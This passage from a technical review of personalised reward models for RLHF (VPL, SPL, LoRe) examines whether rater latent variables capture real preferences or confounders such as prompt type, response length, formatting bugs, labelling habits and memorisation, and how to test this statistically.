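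Most of SPL's improvement depends on the flow. When Kim and Kim removed it from the 8B model, the latent collapsed on the four-type data regardless of which other changes they kept. Accuracy was 59.1% with the flow alone, about 62.1% with either of the other changes added, and 62.2% with both. The mirroring loss therefore added only about 0.1 points to a model that already had the other two changes. Splitting c mattered more, since replacing the split with an ordinary flow reduced accuracy to 60.6%.

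SPL's lead over the pooled model also depends on the number of pairs per rater, and it fell to 1.2 points with two to four pairs instead of up to eight. SPL worked well with noisy labels, reaching 61.4% with the 3B model after Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of them. But all of these raters were simulated and followed a single attribute, so the results don't show how often VPL collapses on real people's labels or whether SPL would help there.

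### Numerical failures in robotics tasks

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) also reports posterior collapse in VPL, but uses the term for a numerical failure. The paper compares VPL on simulated driving and robotics tasks with its own method, which doesn't require labels to be linked to raters. In two of these tasks, a walking humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, VPL's encoder began to return "not a number", a computer's marker for an undefined result, as the mean of z.

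This was a numerical failure rather than a collapse, because an undefined latent breaks training altogether, while a collapsed model trains normally and produces valid scores that are the same for everyone. Kalra and colleagues got VPL to train by giving the encoder fewer labelled pairs at a time, 20 instead of 30 for the kitchen and one for the humanoid.

Their accuracy results are better evidence that VPL wasn't using the latent. In the simplest kitchen task, one simulated user wanted the robot to open the microwave and the other wanted it to move the kettle. VPL's mean accuracy over five training runs was 63.2% for the first user and 37.6% for the second, each with a standard deviation of about 39 points. Yet the average over the two users was 50.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Runs that did well for one user must therefore have done about as badly for the other, as would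 happen if VPL gave both users the same scores. The difference between the users could be learned from the data, because Kalra and colleagues' method reached 90.4% without rater identities. This was the only one of their six tasks in which VPL beat the pooled model, and it did so by 0.4 points.

### Checks for a trained model

Three checks can show whether a trained model uses its latent. The simplest measures how far each rater's latent is from the prior. With the standard bell-curve prior, the divergence is

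KL = ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1),

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's j-th dimension. *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) recommends looking at each dimension separately, since some can collapse while others remain informative. A value near zero for every rater means that the encoder is returning the prior.

A larger value doesn't prove that the latent distinguishes between raters. If every rater had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in some dimension, the divergence in that dimension would be 0.5, even though it contained no information about any rater. Counting active units avoids this problem because it measures variation between raters. But the count isn't enough either, because VPL's two-type results show that the latent can vary without helping the reward network.

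The second check replaces every rater's z with the average z across raters and measures how much held-out accuracy falls. Eldagla and colleagues did much the same by setting all personal parts to zero. "The mean of z" can also refer to the centre of one rater's own distribution, but that centre would not work for this check. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of VPL that uses it in ordinary evaluation, so substituting it would leave all the personal information in place.

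If replacing each rater's latent with the average doesn't change accuracy, the latent isn't helping. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose the raters form two groups, with latents near +1 and −1. The average is 0, which no rater has and the reward network may never have been trained on, so its predictions there could be poor for that reason alone. Kim and Kim ran a similar check with random draws from the prior instead of the average, and it has the same weakness. A comparison with a separately trained pooled model is therefore also necessary.

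The third check is the inverted-label test. Kim and Kim's version can be extended by scoring held-out pairs with the inverted rater's latent and counting how many predicted choices reverse. This tests the reward network as well as the encoder. Some pairs may not reverse even in a good model, because an inverted rater can be unlike any real one. In Pets, for example, the inverted rater prefers rabbits to birds, which neither type of rater does. The test is also weak evidence for SPL, because SPL's training directly rewards mirrored latents.

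LoRe and the other methods without an encoder have no posterior that could collapse, but their latents can still go unused if the fitted weights are nearly the same for every rater. The second check works unchanged for these methods, and the third requires refitting each rater's weights to the inverted labels.

Plots of the latents are less reliable than any of these checks. Koo and colleagues concluded that a federated version of VPL had collapsed, because the latents of two groups overlapped in a two-dimensional plot. With ten clients and Qwen-2, however, GPT-4 rated 62.2% of that version's answers as more helpful than those of an untrained baseline, compared with 48.9% for the better of two pooled methods. Either the model was using the latent after all, or some other difference between the methods produced the gain.

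Clear separation can also be misleading. In the same experiment, half the clients held only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness, so the encoder could have separated the groups by recognising which kind of conversation each client held. Moreover, in Koo and colleagues' formula, z adds one amount to response A's score and another to response B's, whatever the responses contain. If z is fixed for each rater, it can represent a habit of choosing the first response but not a preference for harmless ones.

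A latent could pass all three checks and still have nothing to do with values. If one rater always picks the shorter answer and another the longer, their latents will differ, inverting the labels will swap them, and removing them will lower accuracy. A latent that reflects topic can pass the first two checks, and topic can influence the scores even when a latent passes the third. SPL deliberately keeps the part of c that doesn't change when the labels are inverted. Kim and Kim describe this part as background information, and it would include what a rater tends to ask about. Even scoring one rater's pairs with another rater's latent shows only that the latent suits the person, and a latent for length would pass that test too.

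## What else could the latent variable be recording?

A latent that passes these checks reflects some difference between raters that affects their choices, but raters differ in more than what they like. They ask different questions, have different labeling habits, and in some datasets read answers from different models. A latent can record any of these differences if doing so helps the model fit its training pairs.

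### Prompts that raters write themselves

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse each comparison as if it were a treatment in a medical trial, where the treatment is a prompt with two responses and the outcome is the label. A given rater would make some choice for every possible pair, but researchers observe only the choices for pairs the rater receives, so a reward model has to infer the rest.

This inference is safe if two conditions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the choices a rater would make are unrelated to which pairs the rater receives. Let L(x; y, y′) be the choice the rater would make between responses y and y′ to prompt x, and let (X, Y, Y′) be the prompt and responses the rater actually receives. The condition is then

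L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) for every x, y and y′,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Assigning prompts at random satisfies it. Letting raters write their own prompts can easily violate it, because a rater's circumstances, C, may shape both what they ask and what they like in an answer. If medical experts ask most of the medical questions, the people who judge jargon-filled answers are not typical of everyone who might read one.

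The second condition, overlap, is that every kind of rater has some chance of receiving every kind of pair. If only experts ask about drug interactions, no amount of data will show how lay people would judge the answers. Overlap can't hold for exact texts, because there are far too many of them and often only one person rates each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require it only for the properties that affect people's choices, such as topic and length, so that a model can learn about one text from similar ones.

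A rater latent in effect estimates C. If the estimate is good, the model can learn separate preferences for experts and lay people, and unconfoundedness has to hold only among raters with the same C. But even a perfect latent can't make up for missing overlap, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's case study shows.

The study uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset in two parts. Raters judged responses for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in the other, and the two parts have different prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels, so every pair of responses has one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to simulate raters with one objective or the other. They varied ρ, the share of training examples whose prompt comes from the part of the dataset that matches the rater's objective. At ρ = 0.5 the prompts are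 random with respect to the rater's objective, and at ρ = 1 they are split as in the original data.

Each training set had 30,000 examples, and the models received the rater's objective as an input, which is like having a perfect latent. The basic model joined the objective to the text's embedding. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and a training penalty discouraged its text representation from revealing the rater's objective.

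| Held-out pairwise accuracy (%), from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching prompts, basic model | 60.9 | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Matching prompts, adversarial model | 66.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Other prompts, basic model | 60.0 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Other prompts, adversarial model | 63.7 | 62.3 | 58.9 | 53.5 |

As ρ rises, both models get better on the prompts that a rater would typically write and worse on the others. At ρ = 1 they are little better than chance on the others, and the adversarial penalty doesn't help. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal this, because its prompts come from the same raters as the training data. At ρ = 1 it would contain only prompts typical of their raters, and the adversarial model would score 68.4%, its best result. Real raters may be easier to model, since half of the labels in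 this study are synthetic and the two objectives can conflict directly. But real raters don't state their objectives, which may make them harder to model.

### An invented example

Prompts can create the appearance of a personal preference even among people who like exactly the same things. Suppose everyone picks the more detailed answer 80% of the time on technical prompts and 30% of the time on casual ones. There are as many physicians as lay people. Physicians write 80% technical prompts, and lay people write 20%. The share of comparisons in which each group picks detail is then

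- physicians: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%
- lay people: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

Physicians seem to like detail and lay people seem to like brevity, though on any given type of prompt they don't differ at all. A reward model that didn't take account of the type of prompt would fit a reward difference of about +0.85 for physicians and −0.41 for lay people. The two groups' latents would be clearly separated, and they would improve prediction:

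| Model in the invented example | Accuracy on raters' own prompts |
|---|---|
| Pooled, without prompt type | 55% |
| With a latent, without prompt type | 65% |
| The same model with the two groups' latents exchanged | 35% |
| Pooled, with prompt type | 75% |
| With a latent and prompt type | 75% |

The latent adds nothing to a pooled model that takes account of prompt type, so it may be recording the types of prompt each rater usually writes. This could explain why it adds ten points to the pooled model without prompt type, and why exchanging the latents between raters lowers the score by thirty, although both results look like strong evidence of personalisation. The latent would also make predictions worse outside the raters' usual topics. If a physician asked a casual question, the model with the latent but without prompt type would predict a preference for detail and be wrong 70% of the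 time.

Unconfoundedness holds in this example, because a physician and a lay person would make the same choices on the same pairs. Comparing their overall rates is a mistake because it ignores what they asked. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts, the two groups do have different preferences, and the pooled model also makes errors. It learns from the experts that medical questions should be answered with jargon, and then favours jargon when a lay person asks one.

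Real reward models receive the prompt, so they could learn that technical questions call for detail. How well they learn this depends on their architecture. LoRe, for example, fits a linear layer on fixed embeddings, so it can use this pattern only to the extent that the embeddings already represent how well a response's level of detail suits its prompt. The latent variable can still record whatever the model fails to learn about prompts.

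Preferences in PRISM vary with the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the weight participants put on answer length was 1.38 rating points higher for each standard deviation of prompt length, and 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. Someone who usually writes long prompts would therefore seem to like long answers more than other people do. But when Chen and colleagues accounted for these effects, their estimate of how much participants differ in their weight on length hardly changed, so prompts don't seem to explain those differences.

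### Length, lists and refusals

The responses offer a latent just as much to record. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of 29,347 responses from the first turns of PRISM conversations. They modelled each rating as

rating = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ + π + error,

where α is the general level of ratings in that conversation, the x's are the features, μ depends on which model wrote the response, and π depends on where it appeared on the screen. Because each conversation has its own α, the weights β come only from comparing responses that one person gave to one prompt.

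Length had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points on the 100-point scale. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusal or disclaimer language with 2.14 fewer. PRISM's survey had no questions about any of these features. Some features that Chen and colleagues designed to match the survey's questions had smaller weights. Phrases expressing caution, their measure of safety, had a weight of 0.05.

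These are averages over all participants, but a rater-specific latent variable would need differences between people to record. Chen and colleagues found stable differences, especially in how much weight participants gave to length. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so some may have rewarded length because they wanted information rather than for its own sake.

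By contrast, Eldagla and colleagues concluded that length does not predict preference in the Community Alignment dataset. They tested the rule that the response with more words wins, and it was right for 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs. Counting characters instead gave 49.6%.

The two results contrast partly because they are expressed differently. Chen and colleagues give each feature's weight in rating points, with other features held constant, and participants' ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points. A feature can have a clear weight on that scale and still determine the preferred response in few comparisons. Chen and colleagues also used all their first-turn weights together to predict which of two responses a participant would prefer in PRISM's later turns. They were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, which is not very far above the word-count result.

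Which models wrote the responses probably matters as well. PRISM's first turns mix responses from 21 models, whereas all four candidates for a turn in Community Alignment come from the same model (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026, *What do Reward Models Memorize?*). Chen and colleagues' equation removes each model's average advantage, but a short response from a weak model may still be a failed answer where one from a good model is not. In PRISM's later turns, where both responses also come from one model, the weight on length was 1.84 points, a third of its first-turn value.

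The two studies' designs may also have widened the gap. PRISM asked the models for 50 words or fewer, and one more sentence can add a good deal to an answer that short. Community Alignment generated responses that were meant to differ more than usual, so its raters may have had more important differences to judge than length. No study has separated these explanations.

A rule could be right half the time overall even if individual raters have strong but opposite tastes, as with the raters who like detail or brevity. Eldagla and colleagues' model could have represented such tastes, but its personal part did not improve held-out accuracy on Community Alignment. Large, opposite preferences about length are therefore unlikely in the data they used.

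Properties of responses also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a rater is rewarding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with UltraFeedback. They created labels from a reward that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and following instructions at ¾, then trained ordinary reward models on data in which the two properties were correlated to different degrees. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy was 69.3% when the correlation was zero and 67.6% when it was 0.9. On pairs where the more truthful response followed instructions less well, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% between the same two training correlations. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation is 0.63.

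A rater's latent variable may record a preference for a style of reply rather than a personal value. If the religious replies to grieving users in a dataset were also the longer and warmer ones, a religious rater and a rater who likes long, warm replies would make the same choices and could end up with the same latent. Only pairs that separate these properties, such as a short religious reply and a long secular one, would distinguish the two raters.

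### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

Sometimes the difference between chosen and rejected responses comes from a programming error. Eldagla and colleagues found one when they used LoRe's public code as a baseline. Its data preparation code stored each chosen response as a string but each rejected response as a Python list. When the code inserted the responses into a chat template, the chosen one appeared as ordinary prose and the rejected one with the square brackets, quotation marks and commas that Python uses to display a list.

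Every rejected response in the dataset was therefore in brackets. A reward model could identify the preferred response by giving bracketed text a low score, without representing anything about the response's content. The held-out pairs had gone through the same code, so their rejected responses were in brackets too, and testing on them couldn't reveal the problem. Eldagla and colleagues report that all of LoRe's basis rewards converged on the one direction in the embedding that distinguished bracketed text from prose. When all the basis rewards are the same, a rater's weights on them make no difference.

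Eldagla and colleagues corrected the code so that both responses appeared as plain text. They also discarded 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response, which the original code had represented as an empty pair of brackets. LoRe's held-out accuracy then fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it was built on, which scores 59.0% on PRISM without further training.

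Eldagla and colleagues found a second error in the same code. LoRe's released version can apply a penalty that keeps the basis rewards close to the scoring layer of the existing reward model, but the code loaded that model without its scoring layer and used one column of an unrelated internal layer instead. They loaded the correct layer, both for the penalty and for measuring the existing model's accuracy.

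Eldagla and colleagues were proposing a rival method when they reported this fault, but it is in public code that others can inspect. They also report in a footnote that Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the preprocessing fault had affected LoRe's published accuracies. That footnote is the only source for Bose and colleagues' side, and no public correction has been found.

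It is unclear how far the fault explains the published results. It would have helped every method equally, because the brackets marked the rejected response for every rater. A pooled model trained on the faulty data should therefore also have scored close to 98%, yet Bose and colleagues report no accuracy above 71% on PRISM. Their experiments may have used a different version of the code, or data in which only some of the pairs had the fault. Until someone repeats the experiment with corrected data, LoRe's ten-point gain for new raters in PRISM can't count as evidence of personalisation. Eldagla and colleagues did not test the TL;DR summaries, where LoRe's gains were smaller, so we don't know whether those results are sound.

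An accuracy of 98% should arouse suspicion, because people judging open-ended answers are rarely that consistent, and a model can't predict choices more reliably than raters make them. Smaller faults would be harder to notice. If the brackets had appeared in only a tenth of the pairs, they would have raised accuracy by a few points, about as much as successful personalisation might.

### Labelling habits

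A latent can also record labelling habits, such as a tendency to choose the response on the left. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the usual model, in which both responses are scored by the same function, leaves no room for such a habit. The simplest way to include it is to add a constant b for each rater:

P(left preferred to right) = σ(r(left) − r(right) + b).

With b = 0.4, the rater picks the left-hand response 60% of the time when the two are equally good.

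Many datasets store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response, which discards the order. A latent then can't represent b directly, but the habit still affects it. Suppose a rater has a reward difference of +1 in favour of detailed responses and a strong preference for the left, with b = 2. This rater picks the detailed response 95% of the time when it is on the left and 27% of the time when it is on the right. If it appears equally often on each side, the average is 61%, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.45. A model without the order would underestimate how much the rater cares about detail by more than half.

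Careless or tired raters would have the same effect, since random choices also pull the average towards 50%. Latents may therefore differ partly because some people label more consistently than others. This difference is real and helps a model predict how certain a choice is, but it doesn't change which response the model predicts the rater will prefer.

When the data contain ratings, the latent variable could be recording how each person uses the rating scale. One PRISM participant might give two responses 90 and 10, while another gives the same responses 55 and 45. If a model is trained only on the order of the ratings, the two participants look identical. If it is also trained on the size of the gap, as Verhoeven and colleagues' models for PRISM were, the first participant seems to have much stronger preferences. Chen and colleagues corrected for this in their analysis of individual differences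 by dividing each rating by how widely the participant's ratings varied. Survey answers can reflect similar habits. Of the 1,396 participants in Chen and colleagues' analysis, 33 gave all seven attributes of AI responses the same importance rating.

Other influences on labels change from hour to hour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's current mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion may shift what they reward. They focus mainly on paid workers who label distressing material for long periods, and suggest that these workers may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

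In their model, a fraction f of the labels comes from people in such a state, and the state changes the probability of preferring a given response by δ. The overall probability is then

p = p₀ + f · δ,

where p₀ is the probability without the effect. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a response that would win 50% of the time wins 53%. The fitted reward difference moves by 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, because it is in the same direction each time.

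These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and propose testing it by looking for preferences that drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. They say that direct evidence from people who compare AI responses is limited. Most of what researchers know about strain among such workers comes from content moderation.

If the effect exists, a rater latent could absorb a state that only one person was in, whereas Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about states that many raters share and that distort a pooled model. If someone gave all their labels on one bad afternoon, the data would not distinguish their mood from a lasting preference. States could also be confounded with topics, since a grieving person may both ask about loss and want gentler answers than usual. Isolating the effect of a person's state would require labels from the same person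 on different days.

### Memorised training pairs

The possibilities so far all involve some regularity in the rater's behaviour or data. A latent can also record accidents of the particular pairs it was fitted to. Reward models memorise such details even without a latent, as Verhoeven and colleagues showed. They trained the same pooled model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, using Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. Their measure of memorisation for a pair is

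P(correct when the pair was in training) − P(correct when it was not).

A value near zero means the model predicts the choice about equally well whether or not it was trained on that pair. A high value means it gets the pair right only after training on it.

In PRISM, the choices that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorise were often exceptions to simple rules. The reward models predicted that people would prefer longer answers that did what the user had asked. When a participant had chosen a refusal or a very short reply, sometimes a single word, the reward models tended to get the pair right only if it had been in the training data. Which language model wrote each response had an even stronger influence. The reward models favoured the style of certain language models and memorised the cases in which a participant had preferred a response from another.

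In Community Alignment, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from raters with at most a secondary education. These raters didn't differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models were memorising something about this group through its prompts and preferences. It could be a real difference in what these people like, or a result of how and when the researchers recruited them. A rater latent could just as easily encode membership of the second wave, and a plot of the latents might then appear to show a social difference in values.

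These findings are associations, and the estimates for unseen pairs rest on only five runs each. Pairs that the models predicted only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on them, often involved responses that took a side on a controversial political topic. People can reasonably disagree about such responses, so knowing the rater's values should help personalisation most for these pairs.

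Adding a latent gives a model another way to memorise. The model can fit an unusual pair by adjusting the latent of the rater who labelled it, without representing what was unusual about the pair. Eldagla and colleagues' tests of LoRe on Community Alignment, with the corrected code, suggest that this can happen on a large scale. With five or more basis rewards, LoRe was right on 99.5% of its training pairs but 61% of held-out pairs. The existing reward model, with no further training, was right on 64% of the held-out pairs. Eldagla and colleagues' own method, which penalises large weights, was right on 72.5% of training pairs and 67% of held-out pairs.

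LoRe must have memorised its training pairs through the differences it learned between raters' weights. With one basis reward, LoRe is a pooled model. Adding more basis rewards changes nothing if all raters give them the same weights, because a fixed weighted average of linear rewards is another linear reward. Extra basis rewards can therefore improve the fit to the training data only if the raters' weights differ. LoRe's held-out accuracy was 0.4 points below that of the existing reward model with one basis reward and 3.2 points below with five or more, so the differences it learned between raters made its predictions about new pairs worse.

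Comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy usually exposes memorisation, but only if the held-out pairs share no responses with the training pairs. When a rater scores four responses to one prompt, these yield up to six pairs, and each response appears in up to three of them. If a researcher assigns pairs to training and testing at random, a model that has memorised that response A beat B and C will probably also predict correctly that A beats D. The latent can then seem to have captured a preference when it has only memorised individual responses. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by keeping all pairs from the same conversation turn in the same split.

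## How can observable properties be controlled for?

Keeping all of a turn's pairs in the same split guards against memorisation, but a latent that does well on pairs split this way may still reflect only a rater's preference for short answers. To check, a researcher can add separate terms for length, lists, refusals and screen position to the model, then measure what the latent adds.

### Dividing a preference into parts

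Suppose rater u compares responses A and B to prompt x. The log-odds of preferring A, log [P / (1 − P)], is the quantity inside σ in the Bradley-Terry model. It divides into four parts:

log-odds = Δs + w_u · Δf + b_u p + Δg(z_u)

- Δs = s(x, A) − s(x, B) is the difference in a shared score, which is the same for every rater.
- Δf lists the differences between A and B in observable properties. w_u lists how far the rater's feature weights lie above or below the average weights, which are already part of s.
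- p is +1 if A is on the left of the screen and −1 if it is on the right, and b_u is the rater's habit of favouring the left.
- Δg(z_u) = g(x, A, z_u) − g(x, B, z_u) is the remainder, which only the latent carries.

Suppose a rater sees two responses, A and B, with A on the left and longer than B. The shared score favours A by 0.5, the rater's unusual dislike of length subtracts 0.8, their habit of picking the left-hand response adds 0.2, and the latent adds 0.4. The sum is +0.3, so the rater picks A 57% of the time. Without the latent, the sum would be −0.1 and the model would predict B.

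If a feature affects every rater's judgments in the same way, s should capture that effect, and a latent that encodes it only compensates for a weak pooled model. A rater's own weight on length is personal, but a single number describes it completely, so it doesn't need a latent.

The labels alone don't determine this division. The latent could also carry the −0.8 for length, with that weight in w_u set to zero, and every prediction would stay the same. When the feature weights and the latent could both explain a pattern, researchers therefore have to choose which one to attribute it to. Fitting the feature weights first attributes the pattern to them, so anything the latent then adds lies beyond the listed properties.

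### Style-adjusted Bradley-Terry models

Websites that rank language models by public vote already control for some observable properties. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their votes into a strength, β, for each one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group behind the site, added terms for style:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · Δf)

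Here β_A is the strength of the language model that wrote A, and γ contains the weights on four properties: length, headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS measured each difference as (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B) and then standardised it. Before standardisation, a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

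Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for all four properties moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Other rankings have adopted the method. *RSI Arena* (2026) publishes its ratings with and without style control, and notes that Arena's leaderboard has shown the controlled version by default since May 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also controls for how long an answer took to load, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) adds controls for emoji and emotional tone. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which uses a similar adjustment, style control estimates what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

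That estimate depends on which properties are included. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site of the same kind. When bold text was the only style feature included, responses with one standard deviation more of it had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they added four other formatting features, and to 11% when they also added length and measures of language. For headers, the same additions reduced it from 22% to 9% and then to 7%.

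When testing a latent, a model can control for length, headers and bold text together even if they overlap. It doesn't need to establish how much each one matters, because the prediction depends only on their combined effect. Leaving one out is a more serious problem than the overlap, because the latent can then pick up whatever the remaining features don't cover.

These rankings have no terms for individual voters, so their γ is the same for everyone and belongs to the shared score s. To represent individual tastes, the model must replace γ with γ + w_u, which requires several labels from each person and a record of who gave them. Compar:IA's public data have no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't check whether votes from the same person resemble one another.

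### A sequence of nested models

If rater identities are available, a researcher can compare three nested models: a pooled model, one that adds rater-specific feature weights, and one that also adds a latent variable.

Before fitting any model, the researcher splits the data by prompt, keeping the test prompts and all their responses out of training. Eldagla and colleagues did this for a group of simulated raters who all judged responses to the same 60 prompts. When several real raters see the same prompt, as in Community Alignment, that prompt has to be on the same side of the split for all of them. Each rater also needs some pairs from the training prompts, so that the model can fit that rater's latent variable. With this split, a gain can't come from memorised responses.

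Another set of pairs, separate from the training and test pairs, is used to choose settings such as penalty strengths. Eldagla and colleagues found that random starting values alone changed accuracy on these pairs by about 3 points in either direction, whereas neighbouring settings differed by about 0.1 points. They therefore gave every setting the same starting values. Gains of a few tenths of a point between nested models could come from the same kind of random variation, so comparing the models requires several training runs of each.

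The pooled model should be as strong as possible, because a personalised model usually has more parameters and can use them to learn patterns that hold for everyone. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, show how much a text-only reward model can miss. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, then explicitly gave them the length, refusal language and toxicity of each response and its similarity to the prompt. The best model's pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83% without any information about the raters.

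The exact size of that gain is doubtful. Length alone added three points, although preferred responses in the dataset averaged only 16 characters more than rejected ones, and both averaged around 950. The accuracy tables also have no error bars. Still, a personalised model that learned such properties would have an advantage over a text-only pooled model, and comparing it with a pooled model that already has them removes that advantage.

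The pooled model should also let the effect of each feature vary with the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is probably higher in a summary than in creative writing. Across all of Compar:IA's votes, code blocks made almost no difference to the odds of winning (+0.8% per standard deviation), but they were associated with 13% higher odds on coding prompts and 6% lower odds on writing prompts. Zilinskas and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because they sorted prompts by keyword and about a third fitted no category.

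If a pooled model gives code blocks a single weight, a programmer who writes mostly coding prompts will seem to like them more than other people do. The error may stop one step before the latent, where it shows up as feature weights that seem personal. A researcher can prevent it by multiplying each feature difference by properties of the prompt, such as its length or task type, and adding these products to the model. Alternatively, a flexible method such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, can find such combinations itself. Chen and colleagues used such a method for their stronger pooled model of PRISM.

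Next come the rater's own feature weights, w_u, and position habit, b_u. Few raters supply enough labels to estimate a dozen weights well, so the model should pull each weight towards the average. The usual formula multiplies the rater's estimated departure from the average by

τ² / (τ² + e²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true weights across raters and e is the standard error of this rater's estimate. If τ is 0.2 and e is 0.4, the factor is 0.2, and a rater whose weight on length appears to be 1.0 above the average counts as 0.2 above it. Without this correction, the feature weights would fit noise and predict poorly, and a well-regularised latent would then look good by comparison.

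If this second model predicts held-out data better than a strong enough pooled model, that is evidence of personalisation. It suggests that information about the rater improves prediction, but not that a latent variable is necessary.

The researcher then adds the latent and refits the model. The latent may now account for some of what the feature weights explained before, but that doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on how well each complete model predicts held-out choices. If the third model predicts them better than the second, a personal taste for the listed properties can explain the gain only if it takes a form that the feature weights can't represent. A preference for an ideal length, which PAL can represent, is one such form. Adding squared terms, or separate weights for different kinds of prompt, allows the feature weights to represent some of these forms.

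### An invented example with 9,000 pairs

Suppose the three models predict 9,000 held-out pairs, close to the 9,010 that Eldagla and colleagues held out from Community Alignment.

| Model (invented figures) | Held-out pairwise accuracy | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 67.0% | 6,030 |
| With rater-specific feature weights | 67.6% | 6,084 |
| With feature weights and a latent | 67.9% | 6,111 |

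The latent adds 0.3 points, or 27 pairs. The likelihood of a gain this large arising by chance depends on how often the last two models make different predictions. If they disagree on 6% of pairs, or 540, exactly one of them is right on each, so the model with the latent was right on about 284 and the other on about 256. A fair coin tossed 540 times gives a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

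The standard error of the difference is

√[(d − g²) / n],

where d is the share of pairs on which the models disagree, g is the gain and n is the number of pairs. With d = 0.06, g = 0.003 and n = 9,000, it is 0.26 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.2 to +0.8 points, so the data don't establish that the latent helps. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give a standard error of 0.70 points, which is too large because the models share most of their successes and failures.

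This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs from one rater usually aren't. A latent that suits a rater tends to help on many of that rater's pairs, and one that fits badly tends to hurt on many. With m pairs per rater, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation, between two pairs from the same rater, in whether the latent helps or hurts. If 200 raters supply 45 pairs each and ρ is only 0.02, the standard error rises from 0.26 to 0.35 points.

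This adjustment also changes the conclusion about the feature weights. If the first two models also disagree on 6% of pairs, the gain of 0.6 points is 2.3 standard errors when the pairs are treated as independent, which would normally count as significant, but 1.7 after the adjustment, which would not. Instead of using a formula, Chen and colleagues bootstrapped participants, repeatedly drawing whole participants at random with replacement and recalculating the accuracy each time. When many raters judge the same prompts, errors can also be correlated within a prompt, and the analysis has to allow for that.

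At this rate of disagreement, a test would need about 52,000 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3 points. Community Alignment is large enough for such a test in principle. A smaller test that finds no significant gain doesn't rule out a gain of this size.

Testing significance on the training data instead, where there are more pairs, can mislead. When Zilinskas and colleagues added ten combinations of formatting features to their model, the improvement in fit was highly significant on a standard test (p < 0.001), but the model classified no more of its training votes correctly. With 137,000 votes, such a test can detect effects too small to change any practical conclusion.

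### Checks on the latent's contribution

If the third model beats the second, further checks can show whether the rater's latent is responsible. The first is to set the latent to zero or to its average across raters. If accuracy stays the same, as it did in Eldagla and colleagues' tests on Community Alignment, the gain came from the larger model's extra capacity to learn what raters share.

The other-rater test scores each rater's held-out pairs with the latent of another rater, chosen at random, and compares the result with the score from the rater's own latent. If both do equally well, the latent isn't specific to the person. Eldagla and colleagues also scored the pairs with a single global direction fitted to everyone. This third score is essential because a latent can capture something about the rater and still predict their choices less accurately than the global direction does. That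 would happen if, for example, a rater's own latent predicted 65% of choices, another rater's predicted 62% and the global direction predicted 67%.

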